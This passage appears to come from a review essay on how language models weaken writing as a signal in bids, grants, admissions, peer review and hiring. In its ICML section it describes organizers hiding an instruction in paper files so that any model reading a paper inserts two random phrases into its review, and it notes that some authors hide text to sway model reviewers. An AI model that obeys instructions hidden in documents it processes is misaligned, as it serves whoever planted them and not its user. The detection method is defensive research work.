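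The increase may well be smaller, because a bid consists of more than prose. Bloomberg Government's *Janitor Firm Loses Protest of VA Procurement, Ducks AI Sanction* (2026) describes one example. The US Department of Veterans Affairs excluded a firm from a cleaning contract worth up to $50 million because the firm had left out a required certification, and a better-written plan would not have changed that.

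### Buyers who use models to read bids

Some buyers tell bidders that they may use a language model to help evaluate proposals. PubKGroup's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* quotes a notice from US Special Operations Command saying that a model may summarize proposals, check that they meet the requirements and highlight possible strengths and weaknesses. Other evaluators may use chatbots without telling bidders, which The National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) calls a growing legal risk. Nobody has published a count of disclosed or undisclosed use.

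The best-known dispute concerns support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Trax International lost to Southwest Range Services, which bid about $450 million. Trax alleges that the Army's AI invented a weakness in its bid (Washington Technology, *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears challenges to federal awards, rejected Trax's protest in May 2026, and Trax sued in July. Trax claims in the lawsuit that the Army's records did not show whether the winner's listed strengths came from a member of the evaluation board or from an AI tool (Defense One, 2026).

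A losing bidder can rarely find this out. Another contractor, Salient CRGT, raised a similar complaint and then dropped it, seemingly for lack of supporting information, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*. Both complaints allege that evaluators misused AI. Neither addresses whether a model evaluating bids favors those written by a model, though such a preference could decide a contract as easily as an invented weakness.

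Buyers, too, face a signaling problem when they use models to write evaluations. American courts let the official who awards a contract adopt the evaluators' analysis, but the official must show independent judgment. Tillipman, writing in Notice & Comment, points out that AI can produce the narratives and comparison tables that the law requires. A detailed evaluation used to be some evidence that a person had weighed the bids, but a model can now write one for an official who has barely read them.

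### Protests that cite cases that don't exist

Models have also made it easier to write the challenges themselves. Washington Technology (2025) reports that by October 2025, GAO had published nine decisions since May on protests that cited invented or misdescribed cases. In eight, it dismissed the protests for other reasons. The ninth involved a company called Oready, which had repeatedly cited such cases despite warnings, and in *Oready, LLC* (2025) GAO dismissed its protests as an abuse of the process.

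Nine is few compared with the more than a thousand protests GAO receives each year, but the problem has continued. In the cleaning case, GAO could not find four of the decisions the firm cited, and the firm apologized. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, GAO devoted the last three pages of another decision, on a protest by Bramstedt Surgical, to citations that seemed to come from a model.

A reader can easily catch an invented case by looking it up, which isn't possible with a claim to be passionate about public service. But checking cases takes time, and Congress intended bid protests to be quick and inexpensive. SmallGovCon's *ChatGPT is Not Your Lawyer (Even If it Sounds Like One)* explains that this is partly why GAO objects to invented cases. If careless protests multiply, they could weaken one of the safeguards that procurement has and hiring lacks.

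### Grant applications as the nearest measured case

A grant application resembles a bid because experts judge both a plan for future work and the applicant's record. But researchers don't usually compete on price, and funders don't expect their money back when a well-run project fails.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained confidential grant applications from two large American universities. About 1,600 went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 2021 and 2025. They also analyzed the public abstracts of 131,000 grants the two agencies had awarded. They estimated how much of each abstract came from a language model using word frequencies, much as Sharma and colleagues did for papers. From 2023 on, the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign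 of language model use and another with around 10% to 15% of the text attributed to a model.

The study compared applications by the same researcher to avoid comparing strong researchers with weak ones. At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of model use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. At NSF, the study found no significant link, but it had fewer than half as many applications and could more easily have missed one.

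Applications with more model use also resembled the agency's recent grants more closely. Among funded projects, the same move from low to high use went with a drop in distinctiveness rank of about 5 places in 100 at NSF and 4 at NIH. To check whether the wording caused this, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting barely changed the abstracts' distinctiveness, so the ideas themselves seem to have become more conventional. But researchers may use models more often for safe projects, in which case the model wouldn't be the cause. In either case, the shift is far smaller than the complete convergence in the tender example.

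The NIH reviewers do not appear to have chosen worse projects. Funded projects with high model use produced about 5% more publications in the first year or two, but not more highly cited ones. This is weak evidence, because the extra publications may partly reflect the faster writing that Kusumegi and colleagues' preprint data suggest.

*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) is broader, covering 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and the British funder UKRI. But the abstracts all come from successful applications, so they can't show whether using a model helps an applicant win. Later applications may also differ, because NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's own work, and limited how many applications each researcher can submit.

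### What admissions essays were meant to show

Universities ask for essays to learn things about an applicant's writing, motivation and fit with the program that grades and test scores don't show. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which the words applicants used predicted their college grades. The same measures also predicted SAT scores and household income.

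An essay that predicts grades may therefore add little if the university already has the applicant's test scores, and it partly reflects how well-off the family is. Those studies also relied on computer counts of words. They don't show that reading the essays helped admissions staff choose better students.

As with bids, applicants had help long before ChatGPT. Richer families paid for coaches and editors, while others relied on teachers or nobody.

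### Whose style the models have

Alvero and colleagues compared more than 150,000 essays by applicants with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in answer to the same questions. The applicants' essays came from applications to the University of California and to an engineering program at a selective private university. The researchers counted features of style, such as how often a writer used verbs.

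The models' essays varied less than the applicants'. They were closest in style to essays by applicants from privileged backgrounds, such as those who had college-educated parents or came from richer neighborhoods. They also resembled men's essays more than women's on the features where men's and women's essays differed most, but some comparisons showed the reverse, including one that considered several features together.

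An applicant might try to avoid this by telling the model who she is. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025), which shares several researchers with Alvero's study, tested such instructions and found that they did very little to bring the model's style closer to the specified group's.

These experiments used fully generated essays, but real applicants can edit what a model gives them. If many don't, essays will reveal less about family background, which could make admissions fairer, but they will also reveal less about the individual applicant.

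### Better essays, fewer offers

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays and had to confirm receiving no prohibited help, which from 2023 included generative AI. Isley and colleagues counted an essay as AI-written only if GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified it with high confidence as mostly written by a model. The detector flagged almost no essays submitted before ChatGPT's release.

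In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one AI-written essay despite the ban. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among Americans. The true rate of rule-breaking was probably higher, because the detector can miss AI text and lighter help didn't count.

The essays got better, especially those by international applicants. Isley and colleagues had a language model score each essay, and weighted the scores to match ratings by five admissions officers. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity, with less in voice, leadership or commitment to public service. Abbas Nejad and colleagues saw a similar pattern in cover letters, but much less clearly.

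Applicants who used AI were less likely to get in. In 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower admission rate. After adjusting for hundreds of facts about the applicants, such as test scores, coursework and the strength of their references, the gap was 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical user, who submitted two or three such essays. Comparing essays of equal measured quality raised the gap to 2.6 points per essay. The adjustments removed most of the original gap, so unmeasured differences between applicants could account for some of what remains.

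The program didn't use detection software, so any penalty had to come from readers' own suspicions. In a test with roughly equal numbers of human and AI-written essays, the admissions officers did better than chance at telling them apart. Given one essay of each kind, they would rate the AI-written one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time.

Readers also scored essays they thought very likely AI about half a point lower on a six-point scale than essays they thought very likely human, after adjusting for measured quality and the applicant's background. Once Isley and colleagues accounted for suspicion, whether GPTZero had classed an essay as AI made no measurable difference to its score. Readers seem to penalize essays that sound like AI, whoever wrote them, although some of those essays may have faults that the quality score missed.

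Mistaken suspicion is hard on honest applicants. The published figures imply that the officers suspected about 72% of the AI-written essays in the test and 34% of the human-written ones. At those rates, if a quarter of the essays in a pool were AI-written, people would have written nearly 60% of the essays the officers suspected.

Employers on Freelancer.com responded to the writing tool by giving less weight to tailoring in everyone's letters. Admissions readers seem instead to mark down only the essays they suspect were written with AI. This may be because the program had banned AI and its readers saw five essays from each applicant, which gave them more chances to notice its use.

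### Whether poorer applicants lose more

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, analyzed 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. They counted applicants as poorer if the university had waived their application fee. In the 2024 admissions cycle, language models generated an estimated 10% of the text in poorer applicants' essays and 8% in others'.

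In 2020, successful applicants used a slightly more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences than rejected ones. By 2024 these differences had largely disappeared. This is the closest admissions evidence to the convergence in the tender example, but it covers only vocabulary and sentence complexity.

Lee and colleagues also found that more model use went with a lower chance of success, especially for poorer applicants. At an estimated model share of 13%, where their "high use" category begins, the odds of success (counting a place on the waiting list) were 22% lower for poorer applicants and 11% lower for others. Applied to the two groups' average success rates of 12.3% and 26.3%, these reductions come to about 2.5 and 2.3 percentage points. They are almost the same in points because poorer applicants started with a much lower chance, but relative to that chance, the reduction for poorer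 applicants is much larger.

The overall gap between the groups' success rates grew from 10.7 to 14.0 points after ChatGPT's release. Lee and colleagues don't attribute this to language models, since the groups had already begun to diverge in 2022, probably because testing policies changed during the pandemic.

The two admissions studies show that essays changed and that readers reacted. Neither study followed students after they enrolled, so they don't show whether essays have become a worse guide to which students will do well.

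### Universities that read with models

Virginia Tech, which had 57,622 applicants the year before, began using a language model to score application essays in the 2025–26 cycle. Two people used to score each essay, and now one person and the model do. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) state that a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than 2 points out of 12. The limit was 4 points when both readers were human. Staff still make the final decisions.

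In *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025), the university's head of enrollment says this would save at least 8,000 hours. That is plausible, since each applicant writes four short essays and a person takes about two minutes to read each.

The rule about disagreements protects applicants from large errors by either reader, but less well from a modest bias. If the model scored every model-written essay 2 points too high and the human reader scored each one accurately, no second person would read the essays. Virginia Tech says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its public explanation gives no results.

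Other universities use models for different tasks. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used AI to assess the grammar and style of essays, and says that trained people evaluate every application. Applicants and parents objected when the student newspaper reported this use of AI. Stony Brook University has tested AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters. At Caltech, an AI interviews applicants on video about research projects they submit, and faculty review the recordings. Like the interviews that Aka and colleagues studied, these test whether applicants can explain their own claims.

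E-rater, the automated essay scorer from ETS, which makes the GRE and TOEFL tests, gives AI-written essays higher scores than human raters do. It learned from essays by people who usually reasoned well if they wrote well, but well-written AI essays don't necessarily have good reasoning. Modern language models work differently from e-rater and may judge reasoning better. But anyone who trains a model on old essays and their scores, as Virginia Tech did, has to check for the same problem.

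Most other research on language models as admissions readers relies on simulations. In *‘Rich Dad, Poor Lad’*, for example, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues gave four open models 30,000 invented applicant profiles to see how the models treated family background.

### Universities that ask for less writing

Several American universities have cut essays from their applications for 2026–27. Cornell dropped a 350-word essay required of all applicants, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Removes Universitywide Essay Question for Fall 2027 Applicants* (2026). Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia dropped their additional essays, and Georgia Tech told 95.5 WSB that it wanted to simplify the process (*Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays*, 2026). In Britain, the admissions service UCAS replaced its free-form personal statement with three questions for 2026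 entry. GradPilot's *UCAS Kills the Personal Statement. Will American Colleges Follow?* (2026) presents this as a response to AI, but the company sells essay reviews.

These changes don't prove that essays have lost their value. In *Some colleges drop supplemental essays for 2026–27* (Times Higher Education, 2026), administrators said the extra essays weren't very helpful in making decisions, but they may never have been, and dropping one also tends to attract more applicants. Most American applicants still write a main essay, so these universities still rely on writing, though less than before.

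### Data that could settle it

Governments could use their own records to test whether the same thing is happening to bids as to cover letters. They could compare tenders from before and after 2023 that gave price and quality the same weights, looking at how widely the quality marks were spread and how often the cheapest bidder won. If the share of tenders won by the cheapest bidder had risen from 40% to 50%, about 400 tenders from each period would be enough to detect the change.

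They would also need to know whether quality marks still predict how well suppliers do the work. Britain should soon have some of this information, because the Procurement Act 2023 requires buyers to publish suppliers' results against performance targets for most contracts above £5 million. Normally only the winner's performance is visible, so framework agreements, under which several bidders win and do similar work, would allow a fairer test.

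Universities could test whether admissions essays have become worse predictors of grades since ChatGPT, because they already hold their students' essay scores, entry grades and later results. Suppose that before ChatGPT, essay scores had a correlation of 0.15 with first-year grades among students with similar test scores and school records. A university would need about 1,600 students from each period to detect a fall to 0.05, and Virginia Tech enrolls around 7,000 a year. Virginia Tech now also has a human score and a model's score for each essay. It could compare the two scores on essays that a detector flags, then look at the students' grades, to find out whether its model overrates model-written essays in real decisions.

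## Can institutions control the use of models?

Institutions have had to set rules without waiting for better experiments. They can ban language models, allow them if people disclose using them, or ask for something a model can't easily supply. Machine-learning conferences offer the best comparison, because in 2026 several of them tried different rules on much the same community and published some of the results.

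### Two reviewing policies at ICML

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. Before deciding on rules for 2026, its organizers surveyed past reviewers. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred to be allowed to use a model, though only 74 people answered that question.

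ICML therefore adopted both policies. The conservative one banned all use of language models. The permissive one let reviewers use a model to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Authors could insist on the conservative policy if any of them who were also reviewers were willing to follow it. Kim and colleagues report that authors did so for 29% of papers in the main track. Only 16% of reviewers preferred the conservative policy, but half were happy with either, so ICML could find enough people to follow it.

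The organizers hid an instruction in each paper's file, where a model would read it but a person would not normally see it. The instruction was to include two particular phrases in any review the model wrote. If both phrases appeared in a review under the conservative policy, someone checked it by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only commenting on it.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people this way. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews were flagged. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. Each had a designated author who was reviewing for the conference in return for having the paper reviewed, and that author was among the 506. These papers accounted for 398 of the flagged reviewers.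 The other 108 were not reviewing in return for a paper still under review.

### Why false accusations were unlikely

Most detectors look for a style of writing. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* that a person who naturally writes in that style will be accused repeatedly, however rare the style is. People's writing also changes as they read more model-written text, so old reviews are a poor guide to what an honest review looks like now.

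ICML's test avoids this problem because the organizers drew the two phrases at random for each paper, from a list of 170,000. A reviewer's style may make some phrases on the list more likely to appear, but it has no connection with which two the organizers drew. Suppose an honest review happens to contain seven phrases from the list. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for that paper are among the seven is about

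(7 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 590 million

Reviewers wrote about 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy. If every one contained seven phrases from the list, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 11,000. Agarwal and colleagues report an actual figure of 1 in 10,000 for the whole conference. This is far stronger evidence than a style detector can provide, and the check by hand added to it.

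### What the marks missed

The same design makes the count of 795 a lower bound. A match occurs only if the reviewer gave the file to a model, the model followed the instruction, and the reviewer left the phrases in. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But the method was publicly known for nearly the whole review period, and it could not catch a reviewer who used a model only to check an idea or polish a paragraph. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless use.

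Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey after the review process ended, and 22.5% of the 732 respondents under the conservative policy admitted using a language model. The survey excluded reviewers whom the marks had caught, about 5% of all those under that policy. Respondents were more likely than other reviewers to have won an award for their reviews, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

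Much of this use was probably mild. Among all reviewers who used a model, the most common purposes were polishing text and understanding the paper, which the permissive policy allowed. But reviewers under that policy broke the rules too, with 36.5% reporting at least one forbidden use, such as asking for feedback to include (24%) or drafting part of the review (16%). Some blamed their workload, and others had been unsure what was allowed. A total ban is at least easier to understand than a list of permitted tasks. However, the two groups aren't directly comparable, because the people keenest on models had mostly ended up under the permissive policy.

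In ICML's randomized comparison, the ban reduced the use of models but hardly affected scores or decisions. Papers under the permissive policy got reviews about 7% longer, which area chairs rated slightly higher, but about half of that advantage disappeared once Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. So far, respect for authors who don't want anyone to give their unpublished work to a model is a stronger reason for a ban than better decisions.

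### Rejecting papers for a reviewer's conduct

The obvious objection to ICML's penalty is that it has nothing to do with the paper. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions, so if the 497 papers were of average quality, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. Rejecting them deprived readers of those papers, at least until they appeared elsewhere, and harmed co-authors who had broken no rule. Reviewing is confidential, so co-authors could hardly have supervised it.

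On the other hand, reviewers are unpaid and many are busy. Having a bad review deleted does them no harm, while losing a paper is a serious penalty. The reviewers had also agreed to the rule, and each paper's authors had nominated one of themselves to review. ICML punishes authors' own misconduct more severely. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues), abuses such as submitting low-quality AI-generated papers can lead to the rejection of every paper by any of the authors involved, whether or not they knew about the abuse. The aim is to make the heads of large research groups check what is submitted under their names.

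A fairer penalty might be to bar the reviewer from submitting papers for a year or two. Future co-authors could then decide whether to work with that person, which co-authors on the 497 papers had no chance to do. Some of the people Kim and colleagues surveyed suggested such bans. But the penalty comes later, so it may deter people less.

Others object to the marks themselves. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that reviewers for NeurIPS, which also used the marks in 2026, complained that a hidden trap treats them as suspects. The marks can also harm innocent authors. Some authors have tried to influence model reviewers with hidden text, and the computer scientist Sören Auer at first rejected a NeurIPS paper because he mistook the organizers' mark for such an attempt. NeurIPS says it tells reviewers who notice a mark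 not to penalize the paper. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, reports "overwhelming support" for the method from researchers tired of pasted reviews.

The marks may soon stop working. Several people in Kim and colleagues' survey praised ICML's version but called it "already obsolete," because reviewers and newer models could get around it.

### Disclosure at ICLR

ICLR 2026 allowed authors and reviewers to use models for anything, as long as they disclosed it to ICLR and took responsibility for the result. ICLR could reject papers whose authors used a model extensively without disclosing it.

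A disclosure rule is harder to enforce than a ban, because traces of a model in a text show a violation only if the writer denied using one. ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews, but used the results only to alert area chairs to reviews that both detectors classed as entirely generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews, as they would for a suspiciously short one. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews lost their place in the pool. Pangram, a company that sells a detector, estimated that 21% of the reviews were fully AI-generated, so the rule can't have deterred many reviewers.

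ICLR had more success against invented references, which it could prove and which appeared in many papers. Software compared every reference with standard databases, at least three people checked each paper it flagged, and ICLR rejected papers with invented references, subject to appeal. The human checks mattered because the software made many mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. ICLR does not say how many of its 779 rejections on procedural and content grounds were for invented references.

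People who disclose their use of AI may be worse off for being honest. In the experiment by Leysen and colleagues, language models acting as reviewers gave papers lower ratings when a statement said that AI had done all the work. If human reviewers react similarly, authors who disclose heavy use will do worse than those who don't disclose it, and fewer will disclose.

For 2027, ICLR has tried to make disclosure more useful. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* lets reviewers use a model, but those who do must also submit an assessment in their own words and their exchanges with the model. The paper's authors won't see this assessment, but senior organizers may compare it with the final review, and a large mismatch counts as misrepresentation. Reviewers who write poor English can still get help, but using a model saves little time for anyone hoping to avoid reading the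 paper, since they have to write the assessment anyway. The policy even suggests that reviewers skip the model and submit their original text. Its weak point is that a model could write the assessment too, which ICLR forbids but would again have to detect.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires authors to include a section on how they used AI. They must mention help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design or the interpretation of results. The policy only recommends mentioning that a model drafted part of the paper. These priorities are sensible if a paper is worth publishing for its findings and its prose was never meant to be evidence about the author.

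### A rule against model-written papers at NeurIPS

Position papers argue for a view instead of reporting new research, so their text matters more. The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track required people to write the papers and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. NeurIPS explains that model-written text can differ from what the authors meant, and that reviewers then have to do checking the authors should have done.

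Pangram's detector divides a paper into passages and reports the share it classes as AI-generated. The proportion of submissions to the track that scored 90% or more rose from 12% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. The organizers then switched to shorter passages, which produced lower scores, and based their decisions on those scores. They rejected 178 of the 969 submissions outright. The threshold for rejection was 90%, but it dropped to 50% if the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it, and 22 papers were rejected under this lower threshold. Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and were to be rejected too unless their authors could show that people had done the substantive work.

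There is fairly good evidence that the detector rarely flags unaided writing. All 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, scored below 50%. But this rule allowed copy-editing, so the detector also had to tell light editing from heavy use. The organizers tested it on ten passages for each kind of editing, and it made no mistakes with the permitted kinds. A detector that wrongly flagged one such passage in five would still have about an 11% chance of making no mistakes on ten. A paper scores 90% only if almost every passage is flagged, which makes a false accusation less likely, unless the errors come from a style that the author uses throughout. ICML's random phrases avoid this uncertainty, but they can detect only a reviewer's use of a model, not an author's.

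To appeal, authors had to produce a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits. Such a history is easy to keep, but an honest author who didn't keep one can't create it afterwards. NeurIPS expects such records to become normal. There seems to be no public account of how the appeals ended.

NeurIPS is also trying to avoid the problem of detection in its main review process by supplying the model itself. In an experiment, it randomly assigns reviewers, paper by paper, to work unassisted, to freely use a model built into the reviewing site, or to use that model with more guidance. The organizers could then see what reviewers asked the model for instead of inferring it from the finished text, though reviewers could still open another chatbot in a different window.

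### Limits on submissions

Because rules about writing are hard to enforce, some institutions limit how much people can submit. The US National Institutes of Health allows each lead researcher six grant applications a year. For 2027, ICLR has capped each author at 20 papers, and only one of those may lack an author with the experience to serve as a reviewer.

A cap can also restore some information, because people who have to choose will usually send their best work. Suppose a researcher has four drafts, with chances of acceptance of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. If she submits all four, she can expect one acceptance on average. If she can submit only her best two, she can expect 0.8, and reviewers have half as much to read. Her choice shows which of her papers she thinks are strongest, but not whether they are better than other people's. ICML asks authors with several submissions to rank them, which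 provides the same information without a cap. It then alerts area chairs when the ranking and the reviewers' scores differ a lot.

A cap on submissions works only if it is low enough to make authors choose among their papers. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR authors submitted more than 20 papers in the previous year, so the general limit will affect hardly anyone. The limit on papers without a qualified reviewer matters more. Such papers made up about 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026, and about 40% of those had an author with more than one such paper, so the rule applies to about 8% of submissions and would remove only some of them.

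ICLR had good reason to single out this group, since a quarter of its papers were rejected before review, and the rest were accepted at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. But some of the papers were excellent, and ICLR admits that the cap will hold back newcomers with several good papers and established researchers from other fields. The cap also gives people a reason to add a co-author who is a qualified reviewer but did none of the work, so experienced researchers may be offered credit for papers they have barely read. The NIH limit falls hardest on people who lead many joint projects or whose salaries depend on grants. The agency could judge the limit's effect by comparing applications from researchers who used to submit more than six a year with those from everyone else.

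### Fees and signals of interest

A submission fee discourages authors from submitting papers they expect to be rejected. If an acceptance is worth $2,000 to an author, a $100 fee makes a paper worth submitting only if it has more than a 5% chance of being accepted. A language model can reduce the work of writing a paper, but it can't reduce the fee. However, if $100 is five times as hard for a student to find as for a professor, the student will hold back any paper with less than a 25% chance. Waivers help, but people who qualify can again submit as many papers as they like for free.

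Fees don't make the text itself more informative either. Lee and colleagues studied a university that charged most applicants a fee, and the differences in vocabulary between successful and unsuccessful essays still largely disappeared.

The duty to review is already a kind of fee, which authors meet with work. Reviewing a paper once took an expert several hours and required reading it. Now a reviewer can have a model write the review in minutes. When ICML punishes pasted reviews, it is partly preserving the amount of work required to submit a paper.

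Employers might gain more from limited signals of interest. The American Economic Association, for example, lets new economists tell two employers that they are especially interested. Applicants can claim enthusiasm in every cover letter, but a signal is credible because sending it to one employer means not sending it to another. Suppose 63 people apply for a job, and each can mark 3 of their 60 applications as favorites. If they spread their marks evenly, the employer will receive about three.

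A signal like this shows that the applicant cares about this particular job, as tailoring used to. It reveals little about ability, though, and tailored letters on Freelancer.com were evidence of that too. Applicants with nobody to advise them could be at a disadvantage if they waste their signals on jobs they have no chance of getting. A platform or association also has to count the signals, because otherwise applicants could tell every employer that it was their favorite. None of the hiring studies discussed so far gave applicants such signals, so they can't show how much information the signals would restore.

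### Tests without a model

A supervised test measures what someone can do alone, which written applications no longer reliably show. *When the Scaffold Stays On* summarizes the strongest evidence that assisted and unassisted performance can differ, a randomized experiment in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. Someone who saw only the practice grades would have ranked the students with ordinary ChatGPT higher, although they had learned less.

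*When the Scaffold Stays On* looks for the same pattern among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests where nobody enforces limits on AI. Some of them also reached international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The study infers AI use from habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who did not appear in the supervised contests, those who showed these habits more strongly after ChatGPT's release gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference of 6% of the average gain. Among those who did appear, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. In one of the supervised contests, recent entrants whose habits had shifted further this way were on teams that scored somewhat higher (p = 0.055).

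One explanation is that some people use AI to learn while others use it to avoid practicing, and that mostly the first group gets through supervised qualifying rounds. The two groups' practice records could look the same. But programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, and the contestants were teams of exceptional students, so the finding is suggestive at most.

Supervised tests require candidates to give up time and perhaps travel before they know whether they have a chance. Avery and colleagues found that even a recorded interview roughly halved the share of applicants who continued. Employers can reduce this burden by testing only a shortlist, but they then have to draw it up from the unsupervised material they no longer trust.

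A test without AI may also measure the wrong thing. An accountant who will use a model every day needs to notice its mistakes, and someone who is fast at unaided calculation may not be good at that. An employer could instead give candidates a model during a supervised test, plant some wrong answers among its suggestions, and score candidates on how many they catch. Every candidate would have the same model, so a better subscription at home would no longer help.

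## What happens to the people on both sides?

Institutions adopt bans, disclosure rules and supervised tests to protect their own decisions. But applicants and readers also suffer losses that don't depend on who wins, such as the hours people spend on applications that nobody reads.

### More applications for the same jobs

Suppose 100 people compete for 100 jobs and each sends ten applications. Each employer gets ten applications and makes one offer, so each applicant can expect one offer on average. If language models then let everybody send 30, employers have three times as much to read, and applicants can still expect one offer. Someone who still sends ten can expect only a third of an offer, so everyone has to send 30 to keep the same chances. Employers who only have time to read ten start using software to choose which ten. Since an application may now never reach a person, applicants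 have a reason to send even more.

Application numbers have clearly risen, though it is hard to say how much of the rise is due to language models. Cui and colleagues cite a LinkedIn report that applications grew 45% in a year. *The AI trust tipping point*, from the hiring software company Greenhouse, puts applications per role at nearly three times the 2021 level. It adds that recruiters use AI as a first filter because they can't read every application. Jobs were unusually plentiful in 2021, so applications per role would probably have risen even without language models.

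*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) describes the loop through interviews with 22 American recruiters in late 2025. They thought applicants who used AI had stopped asking themselves whether they suited the job, and one wondered why a salesperson would apply to be a content editor. The recruiters had adopted AI partly to cope with the volume of applications, but reported only marginal gains in efficiency. Surati and colleagues chose people who already used generative AI in hiring, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

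### What AI-written job advertisements cost jobseekers

The best measurement of such a harm comes from the trial of AI-drafted job advertisements that Wiles described in 2024, which ran on a large online labor market in June and July 2023. Employers posting their first job could describe it in a sentence or two and have GPT-3.5 write the rest. About 75% of those with the option took it, and most published the draft without changes. The table gives rounded figures from an early version of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024).

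| | Employers without the tool | Employers with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Posted the job | 25% | 30% |
| Average time spent writing the post | 8.1 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Hired someone, among those who posted | 19% | 16% |
| Hired someone, among all employers | 5% | 5% |
| Total applications received | 369,020 | 475,585 |

The newer version, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025), has slightly different estimates. Employers with the tool were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. Jobseekers sent over 100,000 extra applications, but there were still no more matches.

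Wiles said in MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* that some employers only wanted to see who was available. The AI drafts were also vaguer. A post that might have listed four years' experience and two programming languages as requirements instead described a go-getter with a background in software.

Jobseekers could also no longer tell which employers had made an effort, which is the cover-letter problem in reverse. Without the tool, employers who spent longer on a post wrote more, and jobseekers took a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious. The AI's drafts were all about the same length, and the posts that had taken employers the least time attracted more applicants.

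Wiles and Horton compare the cost of jobseekers' wasted time with the value of the time employers saved, and estimate that the loss per post was six times the saving. A rough calculation from the 2024 figures shows that the comparison depends heavily on how long an application takes. About 27,600 employers with the tool posted a job and saved 3.6 minutes each, or about 1,650 hours in total. If each of the 106,565 extra applications took five minutes, jobseekers spent about 8,900 hours on them, more than five times as much. If each took 42 seconds, the median that Galdin and Silbert found on Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, the total would be about 1,240 hours, less than employers saved. The average is probably well above that median, since a few people spend a long time on an application. But some jobseekers would have spent the same time applying for other jobs, which makes the true loss smaller.

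Employers outside the main English-speaking countries did benefit. They had been getting about three fewer applications per job than other employers, and the tool closed roughly half of that gap. But workers accepted 63% of their offers, down from 69%, so some of the extra applicants may have been people who didn't want the job once they knew more about it.

Wiles suggests charging employers 10 cents or a dollar for each AI draft to discourage those who don't really want to hire. But serious employers would pay and still publish vague posts, and anyone could avoid the fee by pasting in a draft from a free chatbot.

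### Applicants without help, money or a record

People who write their own applications can be at a disadvantage whether a person or a model reads them, because human employers now discount good letters and models tend to prefer model-written ones. In the labor market that Abbas Nejad and colleagues modeled, stronger candidates end up in jobs that suit them less well. SUFE reports that less skilled candidates more often get jobs that are too demanding for them. Some people who get an offer because of AI help may therefore not keep the job for long. A few of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed reported higher turnover among new hires, but they could not tell whether AI was the cause.

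Money helped applicants more when the tools were new. Freelancer.com's paying members had an advantage in callbacks, but it soon faded, and good free chatbots have since narrowed the gap. People who have to rely on a small model on their own computer still seem to get weaker letters.

Newcomers have a more lasting problem, because employers who stop trusting letters look for evidence that takes years to build. An opinion article in City Journal argues that this may help explain the poor job prospects of recent graduates, who have few referrals, work samples or contacts. On Freelancer.com, employers did give somewhat more weight to past reviews after the writing tool arrived, but the data don't show that this kind of shift caused graduates' difficulties.

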